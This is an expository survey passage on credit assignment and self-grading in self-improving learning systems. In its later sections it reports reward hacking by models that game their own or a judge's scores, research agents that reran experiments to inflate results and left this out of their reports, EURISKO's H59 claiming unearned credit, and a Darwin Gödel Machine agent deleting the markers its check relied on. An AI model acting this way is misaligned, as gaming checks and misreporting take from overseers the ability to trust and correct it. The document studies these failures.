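Choosing repeatedly among the same strategies is harder than accepting or rejecting edits one at a time, because each score usually reflects several earlier choices and the selector has to estimate how much each one contributed.

Delayed reward is the most obvious obstacle to dividing credit. In the six-round game, a selector that credits each choice with the reward immediately following it assigns all 25 points to practice and none to preparation.

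Strategies can also make one another more or less effective. Preparation is useful only if practice follows, and it makes that practice more useful. Strategies can also interfere. For example, two changes might each double a program's learning rate. Either one alone raises the score by 10 points, but together they make the updates so large that the score falls by 20. A selector therefore can't assign either change a fixed value, because the value depends on whether the other change is made.

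Meanwhile, the learner keeps changing. Preparing in round one raises the total from 12 to 25, but preparing again in round two would lower it to 20. The selector gets evidence that preparation helps only after the learner no longer needs it. The same problem occurs in a language model with SEAL, where rewards become stale as the model changes.

Finally, an agent with a single life never sees what would have happened if it had made different changes. The success-story algorithm and the Huxley-Gödel Machine can both credit changes that came before a success but did not cause it.

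### Four ways to divide 25 points

One natural measure of a strategy's contribution is the loss from removing it. Without practice, the best plan in the game earns 0, which is 25 less than the agent earned. Without preparation, the agent practises in all six rounds and earns 12, a loss of 13. The losses add up to 38, 13 more than the agent earned, because 13 of its points depended on both strategies and are counted in both losses.

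The *Shapley value*, from game theory, removes the double counting. It is the average amount a strategy adds to the total when strategies are introduced one at a time, taken over every possible order. If practice comes first, it adds 12 and preparation then adds 13. If preparation comes first, it adds 0 and practice then adds 25. The Shapley values are therefore 18.5 for practice and 6.5 for preparation.

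| Rule | Practice | Preparation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward immediately after the choice | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Loss from removing the strategy | 25 | 13 | 38 |
| Equal shares | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Shapley value | 18.5 | 6.5 | 25 |

For a set $N$ of $n$ strategies, the Shapley value of strategy $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

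Here $v(S)$ is the total that the strategies in $S$ earn together, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those strategies join before $i$. A strategy that never changes the total gets 0. With equal shares, a third strategy that did nothing would get 8.3 points, the same as the other two, so a selector couldn't use the scores to identify and drop it.

A fair division of past reward can still be a poor guide to the next choice. An agent deciding whether to give up preparation in future games should use the figure of 13, since it would keep practising either way. In the example of the two learning-rate changes, each change has a Shapley value of −10, so a selector that dropped everything with negative credit would drop both and lose the 10 points it could gain by keeping just one. The formula also assumes that the total depends only on which strategies the agent uses, but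 in learning, as in the six-round game, it depends on when the agent uses them too.

### Differentiating through the learning update

When a learning strategy consists of adjustable numbers, such as a learning rate, calculus can supply the credit. Let θ stand for the base learner's parameters and η for the settings of its learning algorithm. One update, and the effect of η on performance afterwards, are

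$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J^{\text{in}}(\theta,\eta), \qquad \frac{dJ^{\text{out}}(\theta')}{d\eta} = \left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\text{out}}(\theta')$$

The learner takes a step of size α to improve its training objective, $J^{\text{in}}$, and $J^{\text{out}}$ measures its performance after the step. The derivative on the right is the *meta-gradient*. It is the product of how far a small change in the settings would have moved the learner and how much that movement would have changed its performance.

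Suppose a learner's only parameter is 10 units from its best value, and its error is half the squared distance. With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step reduces the distance to 9. Raising the rate would reduce this new distance by 10 units per unit of rate, and at a distance of 9, the error falls by about 9 per unit of distance. The meta-gradient, which is the derivative of the new error with respect to the learning rate, is therefore −10 × 9 = −90. Raising the rate by 0.01 should then lower the error by about 0.9, and the exact decrease is 0.895.

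The same calculation handles millions of settings at once and needs no second run. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used it to adjust the discount factor while agents learned Atari games. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) describes the general form, which holds $\eta$ fixed for $M$ updates and then differentiates through all of them. But the method works only for differentiable parts of the learning process, so it can't handle a rewritten program or a choice between two unrelated algorithms.

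Differentiating through more updates also takes more computation and memory. According to *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers usually differentiate through only one update when agents tune themselves during a single lifetime. A learning strategy gets no credit for effects that appear after the last of the $M$ updates, which causes the short-horizon bias that makes programs cut the learning rate too early.

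An invented example shows how the bias arises. A learner's error has a steep part, where random noise in the updates keeps the parameter bouncing around its best value, and a shallow part, where the learner still has far to go. At a learning rate of 1, the noise holds the steep part at 0.5, and the shallow part stands at 2. The learner can stay at that rate or drop to 0.1. (The curvatures are 1 and 0.01, and only the steep direction has noise, with variance 1.)

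| Updates before measuring | Error at rate 1 | Error at rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.46 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 2.14 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 1.66 |

The low rate looks better after one update and after ten because it quickly damps the noise. By 100 updates, the high rate's error is less than half the low rate's, and ten more updates at 0.1 would reduce it to about 0.35.

For real neural networks, 100 updates are still too few. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* reports that programs that evaluated learning rates over 100 steps chose rates several orders of magnitude too small and did much worse than a hand-tuned fixed rate. In a simulated problem with 1,000 parameters, high rates did better than low ones when results were measured after 50 more steps with a falling rate. Part of the problem is therefore that noise hides the progress made at a high rate.

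*Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to look further ahead without differentiating through every update. The learner runs for some extra updates, and the point it reaches becomes a target. The system then differentiates through only the earlier updates, adjusting the settings so that those updates end closer to the target. In the example above, a distant target lies further along the shallow direction, so a learner that must approach it in fewer steps needs a higher learning rate. Flennerhag and colleagues proved that performance improves under certain conditions, and their agent set a record on Atari for methods that do not model the environment. However, the same learning algorithm produces the target, so a bad algorithm can produce a bad target.

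### A discovered learning rule

Meta-gradients can also train an entire update rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) trained a rule on toy environments that determined both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. Agents using this rule then learned to play Atari games with some success.

The much larger successor is DiscoRL, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe how they trained it:

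1. A neural network, the *meta-network*, starts with random weights and acts as the update rule for a large population of agents, each in its own environment.
2. The meta-network receives each agent's predictions and rewards, and determines how the agent should change its policy and predictions. Some of these predictions have no meaning assigned in advance.
3. After the agents have updated, the system estimates their performance and computes a meta-gradient for the meta-network.
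4. When discovery ends, the meta-network stays fixed and trains new agents from scratch.

The version called Disco57 was trained on 57 Atari games and then used to train agents in two collections of environments it had not seen. Adding those collections to the training set produced Disco103. Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules beat or matched the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that discovery worked better with a larger and more varied set of environments. Some of the predictions without assigned meanings came to signal upcoming large rewards and changes in how random the agent's choices would be. Assigning credit across many agents' learning produced a general algorithm, although the agents that use it cannot revise it.

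A small independent test had less favourable results. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared Disco103 with DQN, a standard algorithm from the 2010s, by training small networks for 4 million steps. The table gives the average score of five agents (higher is better).

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
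| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN won four of the six. The four Atari games belong to the set that Disco103 trained on, but the agents in that training were larger, saw images and learned for at least 20 million steps, while Gaspard's agents read the console's memory. The test therefore shows that the rule's advantage does not carry over to every small project, but it provides little evidence about the large-scale results.

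Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. Gaspard also trained a new rule on sixteen randomly generated games, using about 616 GPU hours. Agents trained with the new rule did better on all 26 games tested than agents trained with its untrained starting point, but worse than DQN on most of them.

Credit is harder to trace when agents learn in teams. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) notes that each update to one agent changes its teammate's experience, and the teammate's next update then changes the first agent's experience. A later gain may therefore come as much from the teammate's learning as from the update rule.

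### Making strategies pay for the right to act

A market can pass credit backwards without derivatives. The oldest example is John Holland's *bucket brigade*. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber trace it through its later variants in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Holland's system consists of simple rules, each with a condition, an action and a store of credit. Rules whose conditions match the situation bid for the right to act. The highest bidders pay their bids to the rules that were active just before and set up the situation, and any outside reward goes to the rules active at the time. Over many repetitions, these payments pass credit for the reward back to the earlier rules that led to it.

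Suppose that different agents handle practice and preparation in the six-round game, with one agent acting in each round. After preparation, five rounds at 5 points remain, so the right to act is worth 25 points. An agent that buys it for 25, earns 5 by practising and sells it for 20 breaks even. The preparing agent therefore receives 25 points from the sale, although it earned none from the game itself. An agent that practised in round one would earn 2 points and sell an unprepared game worth 20, so it would lose points by bidding more than 22. The preparing agent can outbid it by up to 3 points, which is the loss from delaying preparation by one round.

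These prices take time to emerge because early buyers have no information about what they are buying. They also depend on what buyers can observe. If the practising agents cannot observe whether another agent has prepared, they will bid the same either way, and the agents that prepare will not be paid for it.

Another weakness of Holland's system is that many rules act at once and share the reward. Suppose that a practice rule earns 5 points a round, and a second rule joins in and interferes, reducing the total to 4. If they share equally, the second rule receives 2 points a round even though it lowered the total. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, compare such rules to people who overuse a common pasture. Holland's system also allowed credit to be created from nothing, which could cause inflation.

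The Hayek machine, which Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, presented as a remedy, closes these loopholes with property rights. In the version that Baum and Durdanovic tested, each agent is a small program with its own wealth:

1. Every agent estimates the value of the state its actions would lead to. It bids that amount, or all its wealth if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays the previous owner and becomes the only agent that can act.
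3. It collects any reward from the world, and then the next winner's bid.
4. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting capital and take a share of their profits. Agents that lose money disappear.

An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because the owner pays itself. Every payment between agents moves money from one account to another. Under these rules, if agents make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the system's total earnings from the world.

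Baum and Durdanovic tested the economy on a puzzle in which agents must copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks among three other stacks, with a reward only when the copy is complete. With a built-in function that counted correctly placed blocks, their best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200 blocks. The other methods they tried solved puzzles of at most eight blocks, even with the same function. When they chose auction winners at random, in proportion to the bids, no run solved puzzles of more than six blocks. When they let agents create money, the agents exploited that instead of solving hard puzzles. These controls are good evidence that the accounting rules matter.

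In one of their experiments, agents earned money directly for learning strategies. Some agents wrote or modified other agents instead of stacking, and earned a tenth of the profits of those they created. Creators of successful creators also received a share. After a week of computing, this system did 30% to 50% better than a control that replaced the creators' work with random mutations, so the payments had selected useful ways of making agents. But the creators' work took so much computing time that the system did no better than the simpler economy without them.

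Kwee and colleagues had trouble repeating the main result and wrote that "making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art". They rebuilt a later version of the machine, with some changes, and their system stalled at stacks of about five blocks. When they installed five hand-picked rules that together solve the puzzle, the system reached 30 blocks, so the difficulty was in finding and keeping good rules.

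*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes a variant with Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The variant's inventors proved that if no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the market follows an optimal policy. The theorem does not establish that learning agents will reach such a state. *Economy of Minds* revives the Hayek machine with language-model agents that share one fixed model but differ in their prompts, bids and wealth. Researchers have tried this approach in areas including mathematics, finance and hardware design, according to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*.

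### Running the learner again without a strategy

The most direct way to find out what a strategy contributed is to restore the learner to its earlier state, train it again without the strategy and compare the results. SEAL comes close to this by training copies of one model on different self-edits. The comparison isn't possible when an agent has already changed a customer's account or a factory floor, because restoring the learner doesn't undo those changes.

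Even in a simulation, someone has to decide what replaces the missing strategy. If the agent practises in round one instead of preparing, it earns 12, and preparation gets 13 points of credit. If it sits idle in round one and then practises, it earns 10, and the credit is 15. If the selector can choose again after the change, it may prepare in round two and earn 22, which reduces the credit to 3. Each figure compares preparation with a different alternative, and the last is the right one for a selector that can recover from a mistake.

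Exact Shapley values require one run for every possible combination of strategies, so each added strategy doubles the number of runs. Ten strategies need 1,024 runs, while removing each strategy in turn takes eleven. At 45 seconds a run, about what SEAL's slower evaluations take, the Shapley values would take nearly 13 hours and the removals about 8 minutes. With twenty strategies, the Shapley values would need over a million runs and take about a year and a half. Sampling some of the orders in which strategies could be added reduces the number of runs but makes the estimate less precise.

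Noise further multiplies the number of runs needed. Suppose scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a strategy raises the average score by 2 points. The designer would need about 50 runs with the strategy and 50 without it to get an estimate two standard errors from zero.

### When undivided credit worked best

An experiment from April 2026 suggests that, in a noisy setting, dividing credit can do more harm than good. *AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to divide money among ten stocks. The agent has a planner, twelve analysis tools and a memory of earlier episodes. In the standard version, the planner and tools stay fixed, and a Thompson sampling bandit chooses among five ways of retrieving memories. At longer intervals, the language model reviews recent results and adds its explanation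 of them to the agent's instructions.

After each episode, the agent receives a score $s$ between −1 and 1. Xu and colleagues use the term *uniform credit* for setting the bandit's reward to $(s+1)/2$ without determining which component was responsible for the score. They compared this method with two alternatives.

One alternative estimated each component's credit as a fixed weighted average. The component's Shapley value counted for 50%, a counterfactual comparison for 30%, and the record of the episode, such as how often the tools had predicted correctly, for 20%. The counterfactual comparison replaced the component with a default and measured the change in score. In the other alternative, a language model judged the credit. In both, the reward weighted the component's credit and the overall score equally.

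The agent learned from 140 episodes and, after a validation period, was tested on 28 episodes with learning switched off. The table shows the average Sharpe ratio over five runs. This ratio is the average return divided by its variability, scaled to a year.

| Credit method | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.13 |
| Judged by a language model | 1.49 |
| Blend with Shapley and counterfactual credit | 1.04 |

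Xu and colleagues blame noise in the credit estimates. The system computed Shapley values only once every 80 episodes, so each run produced at most two estimates, each from a small sample. A language model can identify when the agent ignored a tool's correct warning, but its judgements vary between calls. Uniform credit also misattributes results, but it adds no estimation error.

The result is limited because only the memory bandit was learning in the standard version. There was little credit to divide, and uniform credit gave that bandit the agent's full score. When Xu and colleagues also let the agent learn which tools to use, still with uniform credit, the ratio fell to 0.43. Letting the agent choose and develop planners lowered the ratio to 0.41. They attribute both drops to having too few episodes for so many options. They also tested the three parts of the blend only together, so the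 experiment cannot show whether Shapley values or counterfactual comparisons alone would have done better.

The sizes of the gaps are also uncertain. The test period covers only two weeks of trading, and the ratio for uniform credit had a standard deviation of 0.47 across runs. A version without the written explanations scored 1.68, which was not statistically significantly different from 2.13. In earlier runs, before Xu and colleagues fixed errors in the credit code, uniform credit scored 1.96 and the blend 1.51, but one of the five runs accounted for about three quarters of the difference. Elsewhere they report that after the fixes the blend scored −0.07 and the language model's credit −0.53, far below the figures in the table. Uniform credit came first each time, but the order of the other two changed.

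The experiment supports using the plain score for a short, noisy run with one learning component. It gives little guidance for systems such as SEAL, whose designers can repeat a training run from the same starting point and average out the noise. A stronger test of credit methods would let the planner, tools and memory all learn, over enough episodes to produce more than two Shapley estimates.

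## Agents that grade their own work

Dividing credit requires a score, which in most of the systems so far came from outside the agent, for example from a game, a set of programming tests or an answer key. Outside scores are in limited supply. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that people have to write either the answers or the programs that check them, and can do neither for problems beyond human ability. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *SeRL* that in fields such as clinical diagnosis and aerospace engineering, answers exist but take a lot of expert time to collect. An agent that produced its own usefulness signal could learn from any text or problem.

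SEAL's designers suggest that the model could write its own test questions while it still has access to the passage. This is sensible because the copy that takes the test doesn't have the passage, so it must rely on what it has learned to match the answer key.

The weakness is that one model would write both the study material and the test. Suppose a passage gives five facts about a bridge, and a self-edit repeats only the year the bridge opened. A copy of the model finetuned on that self-edit would score 20% on a test of all five facts, but 100% if the model wrote a test that asked for the year in five different ways. A designer could limit this problem by having a frozen copy of the model write the questions before any self-edit exists.

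Most experiments on self-grading reward a model for its answers to problems, not for its choice of learning strategy. An agent could use the same reward signals to score a strategy by grading the model's answers before and after an update, but flaws in the signals would also affect the strategy's score.

### Three ways to grade without an answer key

The most direct method is to ask the model to score its own work. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) is the best-known early example. In the version that Fang and colleagues tested, the model writes new problems, answers each one four times and scores the answers against a written rubric. Training then makes its preferred answers more likely and its rejected ones less likely.

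In a second method, the model answers the same problem several times, and a program treats the most common final answer as correct. This works only if answers are easy to compare, so it suits arithmetic better than essays or proofs.

In the third method, the model is asked a question about the finished output, such as "Is the answer correct?", and its probability of replying "yes" is the reward. The question can also be about something else, such as whether the reasoning is sound.

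Fang and colleagues compared the first two methods in mathematics. Their system, SeRL, starts from 500 problems, has the model write more, and rewards agreement among the model's answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 74.2% |
| True answers, one round | 49.7% | 74.8% |
| Model's own scores, one round | 42.4% | 72.6% |
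| Model's own scores, three rounds | 32.7% | 71.6% |
| Agreement (SeRL), one round | 48.6% | 74.2% |
| Agreement (SeRL), three rounds | 52.6% | 75.8% |

The smaller model got worse in every round when it trained on its own scores. Fang and colleagues compared these self-assigned scores and agreement with true correctness, and found that agreement was more accurate for both models. The smaller model's scores were especially inaccurate. SeRL's lead over training on true answers comes partly from its two extra rounds, since it was slightly behind after one. In a more even comparison, where both methods trained for one round on the same 7,500 problems, agreement reached 49.8% and 75.4%, about the same as training on true answers.

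### Why agreement can be hacked

Suppose a model answers a problem ten times. It gives 12 six times, 15 three times and 9 once.

| Answer | Samples | Reward for agreement | True reward if 12 is right | True reward if 15 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If 12 is right, the agreement reward is the same as the true one. If 15 is right, nine of the ten rewards are wrong, and training makes the correct answer less likely. The average reward is 0.6 in both cases. If the model gave 12 all ten times, the average would be 1, whether or not 12 is right. A model can therefore earn the highest possible reward on every problem by always giving the same fixed answer. Then all its samples earn the same reward, and training on agreement gives it no signal to change.

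Agreement still works at first because a vote is often more accurate than a single attempt. If a problem has two possible answers and each independent attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority of eleven attempts is right 75% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time. In mathematics, wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. In either case, training pushes the model towards the answer it already gives most often, which helps on problems it usually gets right and harms it on problems where it keeps making the same mistake.

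### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested how long such training keeps working. At each step, their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answered 16 problems 32 times each and earned a reward of 1 for every answer that matched the majority. They trained a second model the same way but rewarded it for matching the true answers. They used three sets of training problems and measured average accuracy on three separate sets of competition problems.

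On two of the training sets, MATH and older problems from the AIME competition, training with agreement essentially matched the peak accuracy of training with true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast with agreement as with true answers, but it peaked at about 75% of the final level reached with true answers. Training on each of the three sets roughly doubled the model's original accuracy.

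On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, before the model had completed one pass through the problems. On MATH, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes. In the DAPO run, the agreement reward jumped just as accuracy fell, and the model's output suddenly moved far from the original model's. The model had learned the fixed-answer solution, writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer almost regardless of the problem.

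Three changes helped:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so a small set of true answers was enough to find a good stopping point. Shafayat and colleagues used 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took majority votes from the original model, stored them and trained on those. Accuracy was about as good and training was much more stable. A fixed answer no longer pays, since it matches the stored label on only a few problems.
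- **Using easier problems.** They trained on the easiest third of DAPO for three passes without a collapse, and accuracy came close to that of training on all of DAPO with true answers. Choosing the problems by how often the original model agreed with itself required no true answers.

The first change requires some outside labels. The second stops the model from improving its labels as it learns, although the similar accuracy suggests that updating them had helped little.

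Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model on the 30 unlabelled problems of a test before evaluating it on that test. The model's samples soon agreed on one answer for nearly every problem, but accuracy held up. They suggest that with so few problems, the model settles on an answer to each one, and the training signal disappears once all its samples agree. A large training set keeps supplying new problems, so training continues to reward a shortcut that works on all of them.

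Throughout training, SeRL keeps a new problem only if the share of answers that match the majority lies between a lower and an upper limit. When Fang and colleagues removed this filter, the reward kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply after about 100 steps. The model often reasoned correctly but always gave 0 as its final answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 ended at 11.6%, compared with 52.6% with the filter. On elementary-school word problems, accuracy fell from 84.6% before training to 1.5% after training without the filter.

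The lower limit removes problems where the majority answer may be little more than chance. The upper limit was meant to remove problems that are too easy to teach anything, but it should also keep training from reinforcing a collapse, because a model that always answers 0 has 100% agreement, which is above the limit. Neither limit checks whether the majority answer is correct. If the model makes the same mistake in 70% of its attempts, the problem can pass the filter and training will reinforce the mistake.

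### Persuading the evaluator

Asking a model whether an answer is correct avoids the fixed-answer shortcut but introduces a different one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics. The reward for each solution was the logarithm of the probability that the same model would reply "yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as fast as when training used the true answers.

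When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well past that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions had become formulaic and no longer addressed the problem. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts compare the weakness to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given.

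They then averaged the verdicts of four models, three of them frozen. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model learned wording that most of the evaluators accepted. Freezing the evaluator did not reliably help either, as accuracy peaked and then declined under two of the frozen models. Shafayat and colleagues' frozen labels worked better because a stored answer stays the same whatever the model writes, while a persuasive solution can change a frozen evaluator's verdict.

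Giving the evaluator a few true answers helped. Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of problems and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

An invented example shows how so few can be enough. The entries are rewards, the natural logarithms of the probability of "yes".

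| Solution | Evaluator without the true answer | Evaluator with the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive but wrong | −0.01 (99% yes) | −4.61 (1% yes) |
| Plain and correct | −0.05 (95% yes) | −0.01 (99% yes) |

Persuading the evaluator gains 0.04 in reward on an ordinary problem and loses 4.6 on one where the evaluator has the true answer, so it no longer raises the average reward once about 0.9% of problems come with true answers. The model writing the solutions must not know which problems these are, and in this experiment only the evaluator saw the true answers. The training method must also preserve the size of the penalty. Standard GRPO rescales the rewards for each problem to the same spread, which would remove much of the penalty's effect, but Rentschler and Roberts left that step out.

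A model can also learn to praise its own output when a separate language model grades it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a model to predict what a terminal, website or phone would show after an agent's action. A judge model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy. The predictor learned to insert remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. These remarks are hard to tell from honest predictions because real software also prints success messages.

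The Qwen Team made three changes. For some of the data, a program checks the prediction and gives it either full marks or none, and the team combined the judge's score with the program's in a ratio of nine to one. Wording cannot influence the program, so it plays the same role as the true answers in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. The team also told the judge to grade predictable content by exact match, so praise there earns no points. Finally, the judge sees only the prediction and not the reasoning, where the model could argue for a good score.

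### Judging research on learning methods

An agent that develops learning methods has to decide whether a new method works, and a single right answer is not enough to show that it does. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train language models after their initial training. The standard for comparison was a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

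Fable 5's method brought no improvement. By a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training considerably. At similar training times, and counting only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure was 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to.

The models' own reports gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances of a lucky score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even when the method does nothing. Both models recognised in their transcripts that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report,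 and Sol did not mention them at all. Both reports also described the models' mechanisms at length without making clear that the mechanisms had little effect or came from existing work.

Newer models had an advantage because they had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of that method, but did not mention where the idea came from. The score alone would not show whether the agent had remembered the method or discovered it.

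The test covered one task and a handful of models, and Owen and Bye leave open whether the misleading reports reflect intent, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Nobody was training the models on their own verdicts, so self-assessment can be unreliable even before such training adds pressure to inflate it. An agent could avoid the rerun problem by fixing the number of runs in advance or by testing its chosen method once more on fresh runs, though people would still have to check that it had done so.

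Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch judges the models' work by the standards it applies to people. Hong (2026) reports on a later round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, where none of six models met the standard for employees.

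A model that grades its own work may also rate its own output too highly, which is called self-preference bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse. This is compatible with Fang and colleagues' finding that the larger of their two models scored answers more accurately, because a model can become better at ranking its own answers while still overrating all of them.

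The harm from this bias depends on what the model is comparing. If a model adds the same 10 points to everything it writes, the bias cancels out when it chooses among its self-edits, but not when it chooses between a self-edit and an edit that a person wrote. An improving agent makes the second kind of choice whenever it decides whether to replace a human-designed learning method with its own.

### Where self-grading helps

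Self-grading is most reliable when checking an answer is easier than producing it, or when the grader has information that the learner lacks. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, the choice of evaluator affected accuracy less than the choice of model being trained, which is consistent with checking being easier than answering. A model that writes test questions from a passage has information that a copy answering from memory lacks.

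Training on agreement also works only if the model's most common answer is usually right. Even then, Fang and colleagues explain, it can raise the accuracy of a single answer only to about the level that the majority vote had before training. Further rounds would help if the vote kept improving, but in their experiments the accuracy of a 16-answer vote on MATH-500 did not. The method therefore mostly saves computation by letting the model do in one attempt what previously took many.

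Self-grading can also measure qualities that an answer key can't. Rentschler and Roberts trained models on problems with the correct answer already in the prompt, then tested them with a random answer in its place. Models trained for correctness, whether graded against the true answers or by themselves, tended to justify the random answer. A model trained to grade its solutions on whether they followed logically, even if the answer was wrong, solved over 80% of the test problems.

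They also combined the two kinds of reward to train a model to answer questions from a text. They tested it on texts that contradict common knowledge, where the model had to follow the text. It scored 28.2% before training, 61.8% after training on true answers, and 70.4% after training in which it also graded whether the text supported its answers. On ordinary reading questions, adding self-grading lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 57.0%. About two thirds of that loss came from DROP, one of the eight question sets, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%.

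## How learning strategies inflate their measured usefulness

Training on self-generated rewards can collapse when a model finds answers that its evaluator overrates. A learning strategy can also raise its score by changing the evaluator, or the records the evaluator relies on, without improving results.

### A heuristic that added its name to other discoveries

An early example comes from EURISKO, a program that searched for new concepts and new *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, in areas including mathematics, circuit design and a naval war game (Lenat, 1983). EURISKO used its heuristics as learning strategies to propose what to study, evaluate the results, and create, change or delete other heuristics.

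Every concept and heuristic had a *worth* from 0 to 1,000, which EURISKO updated with experience. In the war game, the worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 after many simulated battles, because ships with enough armour were immune to them. A heuristic's worth depended partly on the computing time it had wasted and how often changes to it had proved fruitful. Other things being equal, EURISKO preferred heuristics with higher worth.

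EURISKO was good at finding loopholes in the game. A hit on a ship's crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat did not object to these loopholes, since the aim was to win, but EURISKO also found one in its own bookkeeping.

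H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, soon had nearly the highest possible worth (999). Lenat couldn't see at first what made it so good. After monitoring it carefully, he found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Suppose that three heuristics make 10, 6 and 4 valuable conjectures, and that a heuristic earns a point for each valuable conjecture credited to it. H59 makes none but is credited with all 20, so it earns twice as many points as the best of the others. The conjectures are as good as EURISKO judged them to be, and only the record of who made them is false. Better tests of the conjectures would therefore not expose H59, but running EURISKO again without it would, because the number of valuable conjectures would stay the same.

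None of this required an intention to cheat. EURISKO produced many new heuristics, and its scoring favoured any that gained worth, by whatever means.

Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. If he had written a routine to remove false names, a heuristic could have disabled the routine, kept its unearned credit, and outscored heuristics that had earned theirs. A second routine to guard the first could have been disabled in the same way. Lenat's solution was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He gives few details of what this code did.

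### Removing the evidence behind a check

Decades later, the Darwin Gödel Machine got around a check whose code it could not see. The language model in its agents sometimes wrote a tool command and an invented result as plain text, without running the tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case in which the model made up a log of successful software tests. The log became part of the text the agent worked from, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

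Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations to test whether it could fix this fault. Each agent attempted three programming tasks and could earn up to 2 points on each, the first for not inventing tool use and the second for using tools in every call to the model. Markers in the log recorded real tool use. If they also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool, and the check counted this against the agent.

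One agent averaged 1.67 points by making real progress on the problem. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting any reported tool call that had not taken place. Another agent reached the full 2 points after only two modifications. It had removed the markers that the check looked for, although its instructions said not to change them, so the check reported success even though the fault remained.

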